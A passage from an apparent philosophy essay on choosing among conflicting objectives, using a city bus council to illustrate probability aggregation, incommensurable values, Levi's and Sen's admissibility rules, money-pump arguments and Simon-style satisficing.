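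Mongin considers a narrower rule, under which unanimity counts only if the individuals agree about both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. This rule avoids the impossibility theorem because it allows methods that do not copy any one individual. But two people can agree about a probability and both be wrong. In one of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Each sees only their own ball. An observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd.

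Both say odd. Someone who drew a black ball would expect two black balls and say even, so each must have drawn a white ball and assumed the other was black. The observer can therefore work out that both balls were white, so the number is even. If the two had told each other their answers, they would have realised this too. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses the same difficulty, in which people agree only because each knows something the others don't.

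### Settling beliefs first

A single agent can avoid the problem by settling what it believes before it weighs its objectives. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, argues for keeping the two separate because probabilities should depend on evidence, and a conflict over what an agent wants isn't evidence about what will happen. If the council is undecided between two forecasts as well as two objectives, it should consider all four combinations of forecast and objective.

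| Forecast for the stadium | Expected change in speed | Expected change in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +8 | −8 |
| 10% | −8 | +8 |

The offices agreed on the deal only because the council considered just two of these combinations. Under any single forecast, the expected gain on one objective equals the expected loss on the other, so a council that weights the objectives equally refuses to pay the fee.

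The urn example suggests that the offices should share their evidence before the council combines their conclusions. If they still disagree, the council might average their probabilities, but the result can depend on whether it does so before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose a new hospital will open in the north, in the south or not at all. One office puts the probabilities at 20%, 20% and 60%, and the other at 60%, 20% and 20%. Then the council learns that the hospital will open. If it averages the original forecasts and then updates, it gets a 66.7% chance that the hospital will be in the north. If each office updates before the council averages, the chance is 62.5%.

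Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group can avoid this by taking a weighted sum of its members' values but a weighted geometric average of their probabilities, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. With equal weights, the council multiplies the two probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The chance of a northern hospital is then 63.4% in either order.

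It is less clear that an agent should also settle on a single discount factor. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference that every objective ought to share, which would remove the impossibility, but leaves the question open. Evidence can help the council decide how likely the stadium is, but it's hard to see what evidence could show how much less next year's buses matter than this year's. Some apparent differences in patience may be differences in timing. For example, if a new route takes five years to attract passengers, the council can include the delay in its forecast and use the same discount factor for speed and coverage.

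## What if there is no exchange rate between the objectives?

An averaging council needs an exchange rate, a fixed amount of coverage that it counts as worth one point of speed. The council might not have one, even after settling its forecasts and thinking hard about what it wants. Philosophers who think this happens usually argue for it with a simple test.

### The small-improvement test

In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang imagines a diner choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie. All that matters is which tastes better to her right now. She tries both and judges that neither tastes better, since the sorbet is tart and refreshing and the pie is sweet and comforting. To find out whether they are equally good, she adds whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally good, the pie with cream would taste better than the sorbet. But she tries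 both again and still judges that neither is better, so the sorbet and the plain pie can't have been equally good.

Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good either. (Chang uses the word for things that no common unit can measure. As she points out, such things can still be easy to rank, because a lifetime achievement plainly adds more to a life than a slice of pie.)

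The council can run the same test on its plans. Suppose it has no preference between A, at (10, 0), and B, at (0, 10). If it weighted speed and coverage equally, raising A's speed to 10.5 would make it prefer A. If it still has no preference, no single pair of weights fits its attitudes, though a range of weights might. For example, it might prefer one plan to another only if that plan has the higher total at every speed weight from 0.4 to 0.6. At a speed weight of 0.4, the improved A totals 4.2 and B totals 6, so the council doesn't prefer the improved A. It would prefer A only if A's speed rose above 15.

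This council violates completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.

### Four explanations

Philosophers disagree about what is going on when options behave like this.

| Explanation | How A and B compare |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | A is better, B is better or they are equally good, but the council doesn't know which |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which of those three is true |
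| Incomparability | None of the three is true, and A and B don't compare in any other way |
| Parity | None of the three is true, but A and B compare in a fourth way |

Chang uses desserts to rule out ignorance, because the diner is the authority on what tastes better to her. For more important choices, Chang argues that an agent needs only as much confidence as the stakes require, just as someone can be sure enough that they turned off the kitchen lights without going home to check. The argument is more convincing for desserts than for buses, because councillors can easily be wrong about what they would care about on reflection.

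Vagueness is harder to exclude. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the test can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. John Broome goes further, arguing that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, his argument depends on a controversial principle to which several philosophers have offered counterexamples. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, also doubts the argument and describes a model that allows for both.

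Chang objects that the vagueness view makes hard choices too easy. If it were indeterminate which option was better, an agent could rationally settle the matter any way it liked. I don't think the view's defenders have to accept that this would be easy, since people can find it very hard to choose arbitrarily when a lot depends on the choice.

Chang thinks that an agent can't choose rationally between incomparable options. Someone can rationally pick either of two equally good options for no particular reason, because she has compared them and found them equal. If the options can't be compared, she can only "plump" for one. Joseph Raz disagrees. In his example, someone who cannot compare a pear with a banana may rationally choose the pear because she wants it. Chang replies that if her wanting the pear was relevant, it already counted in the comparison, and if it wasn't, bringing it in changes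 the question.

Chang concludes that the options in hard choices are on a par, which means that the difference in value between them has a size but favours neither, whereas the difference between equally good options is zero. One of her arguments compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks that such a small difference in creativity can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Mozart must then be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. A problem with this argument is that it resembles the old puzzle which concludes that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.

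The council can choose a plan without settling this debate, but it matters whether its problem is not knowing the correct weight. Suppose it thinks the correct weight for speed is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Each plan's expected total is then the same as its total with a weight of 0.5, so the council is averaging again. Levi uses an argument of this form, borrowed from the statistician Leonard Savage, to show that an agent who is truly undecided between two judgements can't be assigning a probability to each. The probabilities would produce a third judgement, and the agent would already have made up its mind.

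### Levi's theory

In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi argues that agents often have to act before they have balanced their values. He calls an option admissible if it is best under at least one weighting that the agent has not ruled out. He requires a rational agent to choose an admissible option, but not one that is best overall, because the agent may have no overall ranking.

On this theory, averaging is one possible way to resolve a conflict. If the council weights speed at 0.7, it rejects every other weighting and needs a reason for doing so. A Friday deadline isn't a reason, because the council can build either A or B without claiming to know how speed and coverage trade off.

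Levi limits the candidates to weighted averages because they preserve whatever the competing points of view agree on, including their shared preferences over lotteries. He wants the agent to start with every such average because leaving some out would mean closing its mind too soon.

When several options are admissible, the agent can turn to other considerations. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe a 1990 version of the theory in which second-order values narrow the choice, and further ones can narrow it again. If A and B are both admissible, for example, the council might choose the one that is easier to reverse. It can also inquire further if it has time. Levi distinguishes the consensus at the start of an inquiry, when people suspend judgement on whatever they dispute, from the consensus they may reach at the end.

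The theory also allows for conflict without contradictory duties. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that unresolved conflict was incompatible with a standard principle in the logic of obligation, that nobody can be obliged to do each of two things when they can't do both. Levi disagrees. If only A and B are admissible, the council must build one of them, but it is not obliged to build either one in particular.

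Adopting an averaging principle does not guarantee an end to the conflict either. In *Utilitarianism and Conflict*, a chapter of the 1986 book, Levi examines the utilitarian claim that a general principle can resolve conflicts of value. Utilitarians agree that everyone in a certain group deserves equal concern, but they often disagree about who belongs to the group. The council could likewise agree to average and still not know whether to count coverage of districts that don't exist yet.

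### The second worst option

Levi's 2006 paper applies the theory to two leaders who must agree on what to do about the Iraq War. They value the possible consequences the same way but disagree about how likely each is. Their expected utilities, with the best option at 1 and the worst at 0, are as follows.

| Option | George | Tony |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the course | 1 | 0 |
| Phased withdrawal | x | y |
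| Cut and run | 0 | 1 |

The leaders begin by treating both sets of probabilities, and every weighted average of the two, as permissible. Since they have the same utilities, averaging their probabilities has the same effect as averaging their expected utilities. The conflict is about probabilities rather than values, but Levi extends the approach to values in his book, and the arithmetic is the same.

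Levi calls phased withdrawal "second worst" if x and y are both below 0.5, so that each leader places it closer to his worst option than to his best. It then can never have the highest weighted average, because its average is always below 0.5 and one of the other two options always scores at least 0.5. Levi also claims the converse, that phased withdrawal is admissible whenever it isn't second worst, and considers this a strong argument for permitting all the weighted averages.

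That converse is false. Phased withdrawal is best under some weighting exactly when x + y is at least 1.

1. Suppose x + y is at least 1. With equal weights, phased withdrawal scores (x + y)/2, which is at least 0.5. The other two options score exactly 0.5, so phased withdrawal is best or ties for best.
2. Now suppose x + y is less than 1. A lottery with a chance p of staying and 1 − p of cutting and running has an expected score of p for George and 1 − p for Tony. We can choose p slightly above x and still keep 1 − p above y, so the lottery beats phased withdrawal for both leaders, and therefore under every weighting. The lottery's score is an average of the scores of the two extreme options, so at least one of them must also beat phased withdrawal.

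If phased withdrawal scores 0.7 for George and 0.2 for Tony, it isn't second worst, because George places it closer to his best option. By Levi's criterion it should be admissible, but its scores add up to only 0.9, and no weighting makes it at least as good as both alternatives. George's weight would have to be at most 0.4 for it to match staying the course, and at least about 0.53 for it to match cutting and running.

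So being second worst is sufficient but not necessary for being inadmissible. The mistake doesn't affect the definition of admissibility, and Levi could replace his criterion with the condition x + y < 1. But it does mean that an intermediate option needs more than one party's moderate approval.

On the same scale, plan C scores 0.4 on each objective, for a total of 0.8. So even though Levi's council has given up the exchange rate, it still can't build C when A and B are available, just as an averaging council can't.

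### Sen's more permissive rule

In *Reason and Justice*, Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. If the council has not ruled out any weighting, one plan beats another when its total is higher under every weighting. C has a higher total than A under some weightings and a higher total than B under others, so neither plan beats it and it is maximal. Sen's rule therefore permits C, even though no weighting makes it the best of the three.

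Levi thinks this gives up too much. He generally favours weak standards of rationality, because people who disagree about standards can more easily share weak ones, but he doesn't permit choosing an option that every permissible weighting ranks below some other option.

Levi's rule also has an odd consequence, which he points out. If the planners offer only A and C, both are admissible. If they add B, A remains admissible but C doesn't. A council that had chosen C might therefore switch to A because of a plan it doesn't build, which violates menu consistency. Levi accepts this, and there is a fair explanation. Every weighting that favours C over A gives speed less than 0.4 and also favours B over C, so once B is available, the council no longer has that reason to build C.

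The two rules differ less if the council can draw lots. A fair coin toss between A and B beats C under every weighting, so Sen's rule then forbids C too. If the council still wants C, it can add balance to its objectives, as Denby could. C is then best under equal weights, so both rules permit it. I therefore think Levi's rule is better if the council has listed everything it cares about, and Sen's is safer if it suspects it hasn't.

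### Gambles between incommensurable options

Both rules compare gambles by their expected totals under each weighting, which can seem strange when the agent has no preference between the prizes. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, discusses a puzzle due to Caspar Hare. A coin toss determines which of two closed boxes, one larger than the other, holds a ski holiday voucher and which holds a beach holiday voucher. A traveller has no preference between the holidays, and adding $20 to either wouldn't change that. Someone then puts $20 in the larger box.

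The larger box has the higher expected utility however the traveller weighs skiing against the beach, so theories like Levi's and Sen's require her to take it. Yet she knows that, whichever way the coin landed, she doesn't prefer the larger box's contents to the other's. Doody shows that no theory that allows such gaps in preference can satisfy both intuitions along with two other plausible principles.

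Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* has a version closer to the buses. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks. She has no preference between keeping what she has and giving up two of either to gain four of the other. Someone offers her a coin toss. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She would gain one of each on average, but it seems bizarre for her to prefer the coin toss to keeping what she has when she doesn't prefer either of its results to keeping what she has.

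Lederman shows that Mira must prefer it, given two assumptions. One is independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing options with the same chance of a third. The other is that when only matchsticks or only marbles are at stake, she cares only about the expected number. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and a coin toss that wins or loses four matchsticks. The same is true of a coin toss for four marbles.
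2. By independence, she is also indifferent between keeping what she has and rolling a four-sided die that wins four matchsticks, loses four matchsticks, wins four marbles or loses four marbles.
3. Now improve the die. Whenever she loses four matchsticks, she also wins four marbles, and whenever she loses four marbles, she also wins four matchsticks. She prefers this roll to what she has.
4. On two faces of the improved die she gains four marbles, and her matchsticks either stay the same or fall by four. Those two faces together are as good as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks for certain. By the same reasoning, the other two are as good as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.
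5. So the improved die is exactly as good as the coin toss, and Mira must prefer the coin toss to what she has.

This argument doesn't require Mira to know how many marbles a matchstick is worth. The same reasoning tells the council to prefer a coin toss between A and B to plan C. If the council refuses, it can't justify this just by saying that speed and coverage have no exchange rate. It must reject independence, deny that it cares only about expected speed when coverage is fixed, or deny that it cares only about expected coverage when speed is fixed. Lederman explores a theory that weakens independence and considers whether the puzzle is a reason to think that rational preferences must be complete.

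### Does every choice reveal an exchange rate?

A sceptic might say that the council has an exchange rate even if it doesn't admit it, because if it builds A instead of B, it has treated ten points of speed as worth at least ten points of coverage.

Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, replies that this is circular. Economists use utility functions to explain and predict choices, but a function they infer from a choice doesn't explain that choice unless it also predicts choices in other situations. Edmonds gives the example of chess players, who judge a position by the number of pieces, control of the central squares and the time left on the clock. How a player trades these off can vary with the position and the opponent, which Edmonds takes to suggest that the trade-off results from the decision instead of motivating it.

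Chess is not an ideal example, because the players have a single goal, winning, and the indicators matter only as a means to it. Edmonds also deliberately leaves the empirical evidence aside. But the demand for predictions is reasonable, and the council could fail to meet it. If the council builds A when the alternative is B, any weights that explain the choice give speed at least 0.5. If it later builds C when the alternative is A, they give speed at most 0.4. Levi's rule permits both choices, but no single exchange rate explains both. If hundreds of the council's decisions all fitted a speed weight of 0.7, though, it would be hard to believe that the council had no exchange rate.

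### Swapping down to a worse option

The same freedom can leave the council worse off. Suppose it has a contract for plan A, and a builder offers to replace A with B. The council has no preference between them, so it may accept. The builder then offers to replace B with A−, a slower version of A that scores (9, 0). The council has no preference between B and A− either, so it may accept again. It has then exchanged A for A−, which is worse by its own standards.

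This is a money-pump argument for completeness. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) maintains that such arguments can defend every axiom of expected utility theory. But incomplete preferences differ from circular ones. An agent with circular preferences wants each swap and will pay for it. The council doesn't want either swap, so its preferences allow it to end up with A− but don't require it to.

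The council could protect itself by refusing any swap it doesn't positively prefer. It would then keep A, but it would miss out if the builder's second offer was an improved version of A. If it knows which offers are coming, it can do better by comparing whole sequences of swaps and rejecting any that ends with a worse plan than another available sequence would.

If the council doesn't know what is coming, it can follow a rule from the 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems* and never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A for B, it must refuse to swap B for A−. The rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, and here the council's preferences allow it either to keep B or to swap it. The post responds to the argument that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility, because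 otherwise they would pursue strategies that leave them worse off.

The council's choices now depend on its history, which someone might object to. A council that had never been able to build A could choose either B or A−, while this one can only choose B. Northam, the town that insisted on compromise, faced a similar problem when it needed to stick to its original policy after the coin had landed, but that required it to build a network it no longer favoured. This council uses its history only when its preferences don't settle the choice, which seems much easier to justify.

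The rule does limit the council's later choices. After swapping A for B, the council has to treat B as better than A−, as it would if it had a suitable exchange rate. It may have less freedom with each option it turns down, and its early choices may have been arbitrary. Even so, the money pump seems to show that an agent with gaps in its preferences needs a memory or a plan, not that it needs an exchange rate.

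### Refining the options

Levi's council can also postpone its choice and inquire. London and Mohseni read Levi's inquiry as a search for the relative weights of fixed values. They propose a kind of inquiry that can make weights unnecessary. In their example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. They think they must divide it or fight over it, until they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker the rind.

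In the model, an agent begins with broadly described options, such as "build the express network". It refines an option by splitting it into two versions that it had not distinguished before, perhaps one with stops at schools and one with stops at offices. It can't know beforehand what it will think of each version, but it has probabilities for what it might conclude. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions:

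- The value the agent now gives an option equals the value it expects to give it after refinement. It can't expect a closer look to make the option seem better, or worse, on average.
- The agent thinks there is some chance that the two versions will differ in value.

For an agent with a single utility function, these assumptions imply that refining its best option raises the expected value of its choice. Suppose the option is worth 5, and the agent finds two equally likely versions worth 7 and 3. The average is still 5, but the agent can now choose the version worth 7. In general, the larger of two different numbers is greater than any weighted average of them in which both weights are positive. The agent gains only if it can choose the version, because if chance decided, the expected value would still be 5.

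A further theorem applies when one option is better on one value and a second option is better on another. Suppose the agent refines the first option, and its beliefs allow for a range of findings in which one version beats every alternative on both values. Then there is a positive probability that refinement will reveal such a version, which the agent can choose without any exchange rate. This would also help people who think that some values could be traded off but that doing so would be wrong, for example because they hold the Kantian view that putting a price on a person violates that person's dignity.

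The theorem's conclusion adds very little to its condition, and a positive probability may be one in a million. London and Mohseni call the condition mild because it fails only if the agent is certain that no such version exists. But the theorem's practical value depends on how far apart the options are. If the council's plans scored (6, 5) and (5, 6), it could easily hope to find a version of the first that scored (7, 7). With A at (10, 0) and B at (0, 10), it would need a version of the express plan that had better coverage than the local one with the same number of buses.

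Refinement also takes time. London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, refining and then maximising, but they mostly assume that the time spent refining is negligible. They show that when each refinement brings a fixed loss and the expected gains keep shrinking, the agent should continue only while the next expected gain is at least as large as that loss. If the first expected gain is smaller than the loss, the agent should not refine at all.

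The council also might not be learning about its values. If it looked more closely at the express plan and found a version that scored (10, 11), the conflict with B would end, but the council might care about speed and coverage exactly as before. If it found no such version, it would still have to choose between A and B without an exchange rate, and Levi's rule would permit either.

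## Does stopping at a good enough option give the best or a consistent choice?

A council that can't say how much coverage it would give up for more speed could ask whether each plan is fast enough and covers enough of the city. This kind of satisficing needs no weights, which was part of its appeal to Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he observed that the "economic man" of traditional theory must put a value on every possible outcome and rank them all consistently. Simon knew of no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity, so he tried to describe a kind of rational choice that suits the information and computing power people have.

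### Simon's procedure

Simon begins with a single objective. Someone selling a house in 1955 might regard any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory, so they only have to sort the offers into two groups. Looking for a satisfactory option can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. In two positions that he tried, a player who looked for a good move instead of the best one had to examine fewer than 100 of them.

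Simon also considers payoffs with several components. A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and have no common unit for comparing them. Economists usually supply one by drawing indifference curves, which show how much of one thing makes up for a loss of another. Simon instead sets a threshold for each objective. An option is satisfactory if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every objective i, where Vᵢ is the option's score on that objective and kᵢ is the threshold.

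The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Set a threshold for each objective.
2. Examine the options one at a time, in whatever order they turn up.
3. Take the first option that meets every threshold, and stop.
4. If satisfactory options are easy to find, raise the thresholds. If they are hard to find, lower the thresholds or look for new options.

Simon expected more persistent agents to rely more on finding new options and less on lowering their thresholds. He gave students and friends a business problem whose payoffs depended heavily on an unpredictable event. They were very reluctant to limit themselves to the options he had listed, and tried to invent safer ones.

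### Three ways for thresholds to fail

Simon acknowledges that a satisfactory option may not exist and that there may be more than one. In the bus example, A, B and C all fail thresholds of (5, 5), so the council has nothing to build. With thresholds of (3, 3), C passes at (4, 4), but so does H, a faster mixed plan, at (6, 3). Neither dominates the other, and the thresholds give the council no reason to prefer either, so it builds whichever it sees first.

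The council may also build a dominated plan. Suppose the thresholds are (4, 4) and plan G, which scores (5, 5), is available. Both C and G pass. If the planners present C first, the council builds it and never looks at G, which is better on both objectives. This is the most serious of the three failures, because avoiding dominated plans is about the least anyone could ask of a method. A council that averages with positive weights always chooses an undominated plan.

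If the council already has all the plans, it can easily check for dominance. It could ignore any plan that another available plan dominates, then take the first remaining plan that passes. But this repair can violate menu consistency. Suppose the thresholds are (3, 3) and the planners present C, H and G in that order. When only C and H are available, the council builds C. Adding G, which dominates C, makes the council switch to H, even though it doesn't build G.

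*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a traveller who chooses hotels in a similar way. The traveller rules out any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another, then uses a complicated rule to choose among the rest. Rubinstein and Salant show that such choices still follow a pattern. If adding G makes the council give up C for some third plan, the council never chooses C from any menu that includes G. This seems a fairly harmless way to violate menu consistency, because having G available is an excellent reason not to build C but isn't a reason to prefer G to H.

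The council could avoid both problems by building the acceptable plan with the highest weighted total. Any plan that dominated it would also be acceptable and would have a higher total, so the council would never build a dominated plan. But the council would then need weights, which satisficing was supposed to avoid.

### Moving the thresholds

Simon's remedy is to adjust the thresholds. If no plan passes, the council lowers them until one does, and if several pass, it raises them. When C and G both pass thresholds of (4, 4), raising each threshold to 5 leaves only G, so a council that keeps looking can also avoid the dominated plan.

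Which plan the council chooses depends on how fast it lowers each threshold. Suppose it is choosing among plans A, B and C, and starts with thresholds of (10, 10) for speed and coverage. If it lowers both by one point at a time, C is the first plan to pass, at (4, 4). If it lowers the speed threshold by two points for every point of coverage, the thresholds reach (0, 5) after five steps. B then passes, but C still fails on coverage.

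In the first case, the council ends up with the plan whose lower score is highest, the same rule the town of Denby used. In the second, it reaches a different plan only because it lowered the threshold for speed twice as fast as the one for coverage. The rates at which the thresholds fall act much like an exchange rate between the two objectives, and they are just as hard to justify.

Simon might answer that agents don't choose these rates. In his model, an agent's thresholds depend on what it has achieved in the past, so a city that is used to good coverage will be slow to accept less. This may well explain where a council's thresholds come from, but it doesn't give the council a reason to keep them, just as a habit of weighting speed at 0.7 wouldn't be a reason to keep using that weight.

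### When satisficing is consistent

An agent can choose a dominated option and still be perfectly consistent. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study agents who meet their options in a list, as a job seeker gets one offer after another. One of their examples is a satisficer who takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option on the list if none is satisfactory. Removing an option that this agent didn't choose never changes its choice. There are three cases:

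- If the removed option came after the chosen one, and the chosen one was satisfactory, the agent had already stopped.
- If it came before a satisfactory choice, the agent had already rejected it.
- If nothing on the list was satisfactory, the last option is still last.

Rubinstein and Salant prove that this property is equivalent to another, under which splitting the list in two doesn't change the agent's final choice. If the agent chooses from each part and then between the two winners, it ends up with the option it would have chosen from the whole list. They also prove that any agent with these properties behaves as if it were choosing the best option according to a single ranking. When several options tie for best, it takes either the first or the last of them, always following the same rule for the same group of tied options.

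The satisficer's ranking has only two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A council with fixed thresholds and a fixed search order is therefore maximising something, though very crudely. If its thresholds are (4, 4) and it always looks at C before G, it will choose C over G on every menu, which satisfies menu consistency even though the choice is bad.

The search order has to stay fixed too. If the planners present C first on Monday and G first on Tuesday, the council's choice changes even though the plans are the same. In later work, Salant measured how complicated a choice rule is by the number of states that a simple machine would need to carry it out. He proved that any rule less complicated than maximising utility is sensitive to how the options are presented. He also proved that the best trade-off between high utility and a simple rule is a form of satisficing that depends on what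 the agent has already seen. Such a rule can favour options near the beginning or end of a list. So a designer who chooses satisficing for its simplicity should expect the order of the options to affect the choice.

### When it is not

A council whose thresholds depend on the menu may violate menu consistency even if it always searches the options in the same order. Suppose it sets each threshold at half the best available score and looks at C, G and A in that order.

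| Available plans | Thresholds | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| C (4, 4) and G (5, 5) | (2.5, 2.5) | C |
| C (4, 4), G (5, 5) and A (10, 0) | (5, 2.5) | G |

Adding A raises the speed threshold to 5, which C no longer meets, so the council switches to G without building A. The second choice is better because G dominates C, but the two choices are inconsistent.

The council's choice also depends on whether the planners present the plans in stages. If they offer all three together, the council takes G. If they first ask whether it wants A, withdraw A when it says no, and then ask it to choose between C and G, the council takes C. Rubinstein and Salant point out that this happens whenever an agent violates menu consistency, so an observer needs to know the procedure as well as the menu to describe the agent's behaviour.

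It can be reasonable to set thresholds according to the available options. What counts as a fast bus plausibly depends on how fast buses could be, and a council that has only seen slow plans may not know what to ask for. If the council first learns from A that a speed of 10 is possible, it may have reason to raise its threshold. But if it already knew that, having A on the list gives it no new reason to reject C.

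Applying fixed thresholds to expected scores can also make choices inconsistent over time. Suppose the council's thresholds are (4, 4). A fair coin toss between A and B passes, with expected scores of (5, 5), but neither A nor B passes by itself. Once the coin lands, the council is committed to a plan it finds unacceptable, and it will switch to C if it can. Northam faced the same inconsistency when it maximised its lower expected score.

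The council can avoid this by applying its thresholds to each finished network and choosing the lottery with the best chance of an acceptable one. It is then an expected utility agent that assigns utility 1 to every acceptable network and 0 to every other. It refuses the coin toss between A and B, and it doesn't change its mind later. But because it ignores differences above the thresholds, it would also choose C for certain over a lottery with a 99% chance of the ideal network T, at (10, 10), and a 1% chance of A, which few councils would want.

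### Passing over something better

The philosopher Michael Slote argued in 1984 that it can be rational to take an option that is good enough when a better one is available. In his view, someone who thinks moderation is a virtue can justify being content with modest wealth, even if this wouldn't persuade someone who wants as much money as possible. *We Are Optimizers*, a review of arguments for satisficing, objects that this makes rationality too easy. If a choice is rational whenever the chooser finds it reasonable, calling it rational is no guide to what to choose. Tenenbaum writes in *Acting and satisficing* that Slote has since changed his views.

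Philip Pettit's reply to Slote, also from 1984, proposes a rule that Tenenbaum summarises, roughly, as choosing the first option above a threshold. This rule is closer to Simon's procedure. An agent who stops at the first acceptable offer doesn't have to turn down a better one that is already available.

A common objection to Slote is that whatever makes one option better than another is also a reason to choose the better one. *We Are Optimizers* gives the example of a man named Moe who has five offers for his house, each 20% higher than the one before. All five are open at once, and he cares only about the price. If he takes the fourth offer, he rejects the fifth, which has more of what he liked about the fourth.

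The paper grants that this alone begs the question by assuming that a better price is always a better reason. It argues instead that Moe must explain why the fourth offer is good enough and the third isn't. If he says the fourth is 20% higher, the same explanation favours the fifth over the fourth.

Moe can justify his threshold if he only wants to pay off a debt that the fourth offer covers and the third doesn't. But then money beyond the debt is worth nothing to him, so the fifth offer is no better for him than the fourth. If he would like the extra money even slightly, it's hard to see why he should refuse it.

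Another of the paper's examples comes from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was on holiday on the Italian Riviera when she had the chance to go to Rome. She thought she would be happier there but was content to stay. In the paper's version, a day on the Riviera is worth 10 units and a day in Rome is worth 12. With seven days left, staying is worth 70. Travelling to Rome takes one day and the hassle takes away 2 units, so going is worth 6 × 12 − 2, which is also 70. Greenspan may therefore have been maximising. The numbers are made up to produce a tie, so the example shows only that her behaviour doesn't prove she was satisficing.

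Ben Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) objects that satisficing can permit someone to prevent a better outcome. Bradley's target is the moral theory that an act is right if its consequences are good enough, but the problem also arises in the bus example. Suppose the builders are about to build G, and the council could make them build C instead with one phone call. If the council's thresholds are (4, 4), C is good enough, so satisficing permits the call. Failing to look for a better plan may be excusable, but actively preventing one is much harder to excuse. A defender of satisficing could forbid the council to make things worse than they would be if it did nothing. The council's permitted options would then depend on what happens by default, much as a bargaining solution depends on the fallback.

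Tenenbaum presents the debate as a dilemma. Suppose a buyer makes two offers for a house, one of $150,000 and one of $160,000. A rule that always permits any option above a threshold lets the seller take the lower offer, which is obviously irrational if nothing else differs. A more cautious rule might permit settling for $150,000 only when holding out for more would mean weeks of anxiety. This rule is plausible, but a maximiser can accept it too, because the seller also wants peace of mind and is satisficing on price to do as well as possible overall.

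These objections apply only when one option is better than another. They are good reasons not to build C when G is available, but they don't apply to a council that uses thresholds to choose between C and H, because neither plan dominates the other and the council may have no view about which is better overall.

### Goals with no best plan

Tenenbaum defends satisficing on different grounds, arguing that some goals are too vague to maximise. For example, Mary wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. At any moment, she would rather sing for one more second than start training, and one second makes no significant difference to her fitness. But if she always acts on this preference, she will never be ready for the marathon, which she would much prefer to any amount of extra singing.

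Her preferences are not transitive, as Tenenbaum acknowledges. She prefers each training schedule to one that is a second longer, yet she prefers a full schedule to none. For every schedule there is another she prefers, so telling her to choose the best one doesn't help. Tenenbaum concludes that rationality must permit her to train at moments when she would rather sing, and require her to do so often enough. If she never trains, she has been irrational over the whole period, even if no single second of singing was a mistake.

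Mary could also go wrong by training constantly and never singing. Nothing about running or singing determines how much singing a given amount of running is worth. Tenenbaum suggests that she revise her goals to ones she can achieve together, such as finishing one marathon and singing for a few hours a week. She can then pursue both without ranking them.

These revised goals work very much like Simon's thresholds. A council could have a similar problem if it wanted decent bus coverage but could speed up its buses by removing stops one at a time. Removing any single stop wouldn't turn decent coverage into poor coverage, but the council mustn't remove them all. It could solve this by setting a minimum number of stops, even though a slightly different number would have done just as well.

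The argument depends on the goals being vague. If each second of training raised Mary's chance of finishing by a tiny but definite amount, she could in principle compare that with a second of singing and look for the best schedule. Tenenbaum is also very sympathetic to the view that Mary may revise her goals in any way that removes the conflict. If that view is right, she may aim to sing for two hours a week or for ten, so her thresholds are no more fixed than the weights in an average.

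### Objectives that give no ranking

Another argument for satisficing is that an agent with several objectives may be unable to build a transitive ranking, and so has nothing to maximise. Whether it needs to satisfice depends on its information. A council that can score options on a common scale across objectives can add up the scores and choose the option with the highest total. If it has only a separate ranking for each objective, Arrow's theorem severely limits how it can combine them, and majority rule may produce a cycle, as it did with the three bus companies.

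Thresholds can work with rankings alone. Suppose the council accepts any company that is at least as good as the current operator on speed, coverage and punctuality. It doesn't need to know how much better a company is, or how a gain in speed compares with a loss in punctuality. If J, K and L all pass, the council can hire whichever applied first, and it has no reason to keep switching among them.

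But this council would treat two acceptable companies as equal even if one was better on every objective. Its comparison also depends on the present operator, who may not be bidding. Arrow's requirements rule out both, so thresholds avoid the problem of combining rankings by dropping some of the requirements that made it hard.

*We Are Optimizers* questions whether such circles reflect overall preferences. A viewer may prefer one television channel to a second for its news, the second to a third for its music, and the third to the first for its sport. According to the paper, these are three separate decisions, each made by a different criterion. If news, music and sport all matter in every comparison and the viewer can't weigh them against each other, then the viewer has no overall preference even between two of the channels, so their preferences are incomplete rather than circular. Thresholds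 can still help the viewer choose, but so can Levi's rule if the viewer has scores as well as rankings.

### Stopping because search is costly

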